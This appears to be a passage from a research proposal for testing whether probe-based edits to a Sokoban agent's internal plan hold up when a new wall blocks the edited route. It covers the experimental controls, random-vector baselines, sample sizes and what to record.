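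Checking this by hand is practical for two levels but not for hundreds. *PACE* (2026), a paper on when agents should make decisions during long tasks, used a Sokoban solver with deadlock detection to find the shortest solution to each level and filter the levels by solution length. The same kind of solver could check each level from the positions of the agent and boxes when the wall appears. It would also give the minimum number of moves, which would help judge how direct the agent's new route is.

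### Why a wall is better than a box

A box is a less clear obstacle because the agent can push it. Suppose the researchers put a fifth box at d in the first level. The agent could push it right to e and then down to T, in three pushes. The obstacle would then occupy T, leaving the original box without a target. The network's input doesn't distinguish the box meant as the obstacle from the others.

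Unlike a wall, a fifth box can be moved, and the agent can't finish the level unless there is a fifth target for it. The encoder also starts route segments at every box, so the new box would trigger additional planning. It would then be hard to tell whether a change of plan came from the blocked route or from the extra box.

A box would still be worth trying after the wall tests, because the agent can push boxes but not walls. If it pushed the box aside and then continued along the edited route, it would have kept that route despite the extra work.

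### Controls

The edited agent should also play each level without the new wall. If it returns to the short route in 70% of games with the wall and 65% without it, the wall explains very little of this behavior, because the agent usually abandons the edited plan anyway.

An unedited agent should face the same wall at the same time. In the first level, d isn't on its planned route, so the agent should carry on as normal. If it doesn't, the sudden change to the board is disturbing the network even without an edit. This could happen because FAR.AI's network can be sensitive to small changes in an obstacle.

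That control doesn't show how the network gives up a long route it planned without an edit, so the researchers need a second control. In the first level, they could start with a wall at x, which leaves only the long route, then remove that wall at step 8 and add the one at d. In the second level, they could start with a wall at u, which forces the swap because Q can then reach only L, and remove it when v or w closes. After these changes, the edited and unedited agents would have the same board and much the same plan, but only one of the plans would come from an edit. This is probably the most useful comparison in the design. If both agents leave Q without a target, the network has missed a conflict. If only the edited agent does, the edit is responsible, either because it gave the agent a new goal or because it disrupted the agent's ability to detect the conflict.

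Random vectors of the same length as the real ones help make that last distinction. The researchers should add them at the same squares and on the same steps. Five random vectors, the number in the published tests, would be too few. Their success rates in those tests had a standard deviation as high as 38 percentage points. With that much variation, an average over five vectors has a standard error of about 17 points, compared with about 5 points for 50 vectors.

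The margin of error also depends on the number of independent level designs. A success rate of 80% has a margin of about 16 points either way with 25 designs and about 8 points with 100.

### What to record

The experiment should decode the plan from all three layers after every tick, mainly to record when the old route breaks, when a new one first connects a box to a target, and which target that is. In FAR.AI's network, the path channels would also show whether a negative value appears at the new wall and spreads back along the route, as the proposed mechanism requires.

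A new route should count only if it lasts for several ticks, say three, because a single decoded frame may show a temporary error. Bush and colleagues noticed that errors in their network's plans almost always disappeared later, and that some seemed to enter an otherwise correct plan only briefly, in particular layers. The researchers should fix the number of ticks before they run the test.

Reading a plan with the same probe used to write it is also somewhat circular. While the edit is on, the probe's scores rise because the researchers have added the probe's own weights to the activations. The layers they didn't edit better indicate whether the rest of the network has taken up the plan.

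The researchers need to record every move, including pushes that fail, and the final position of each box. In the first level, the first move after the release is already evidence of which route the agent is taking, because the short route begins with a step to the left and the long one with a push upwards. Repeated pushes against the new wall would suggest that the agent is following a fixed sequence. Recording only whether the agent solved the level is not enough, because in the second level with a wall at v, it can succeed with either assignment, and the test is meant to distinguish the two.

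The decoded plan and the agent's behaviour may also disagree. If the decoded plan returns to the short route but the agent still pushes the box up, something that the probe doesn't detect is probably controlling the move. If the decoded plan still shows the blocked route but the agent takes the short one, the agent may be acting on a part of its plan that the probe doesn't decode. Neither case fits a row of the table, so the researchers should count both separately instead of treating them as damage.

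The test should run on more than one network. Taufeeque and colleagues labelled channels in four further training runs with an automatic method based on how well each channel predicts later moves. On the main network, this method recovers the hand-labelled box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. That is accurate enough to find candidate channels for editing, but someone would still have to check them by hand before attributing a failed edit to the agent rather than to a mislabelled channel.
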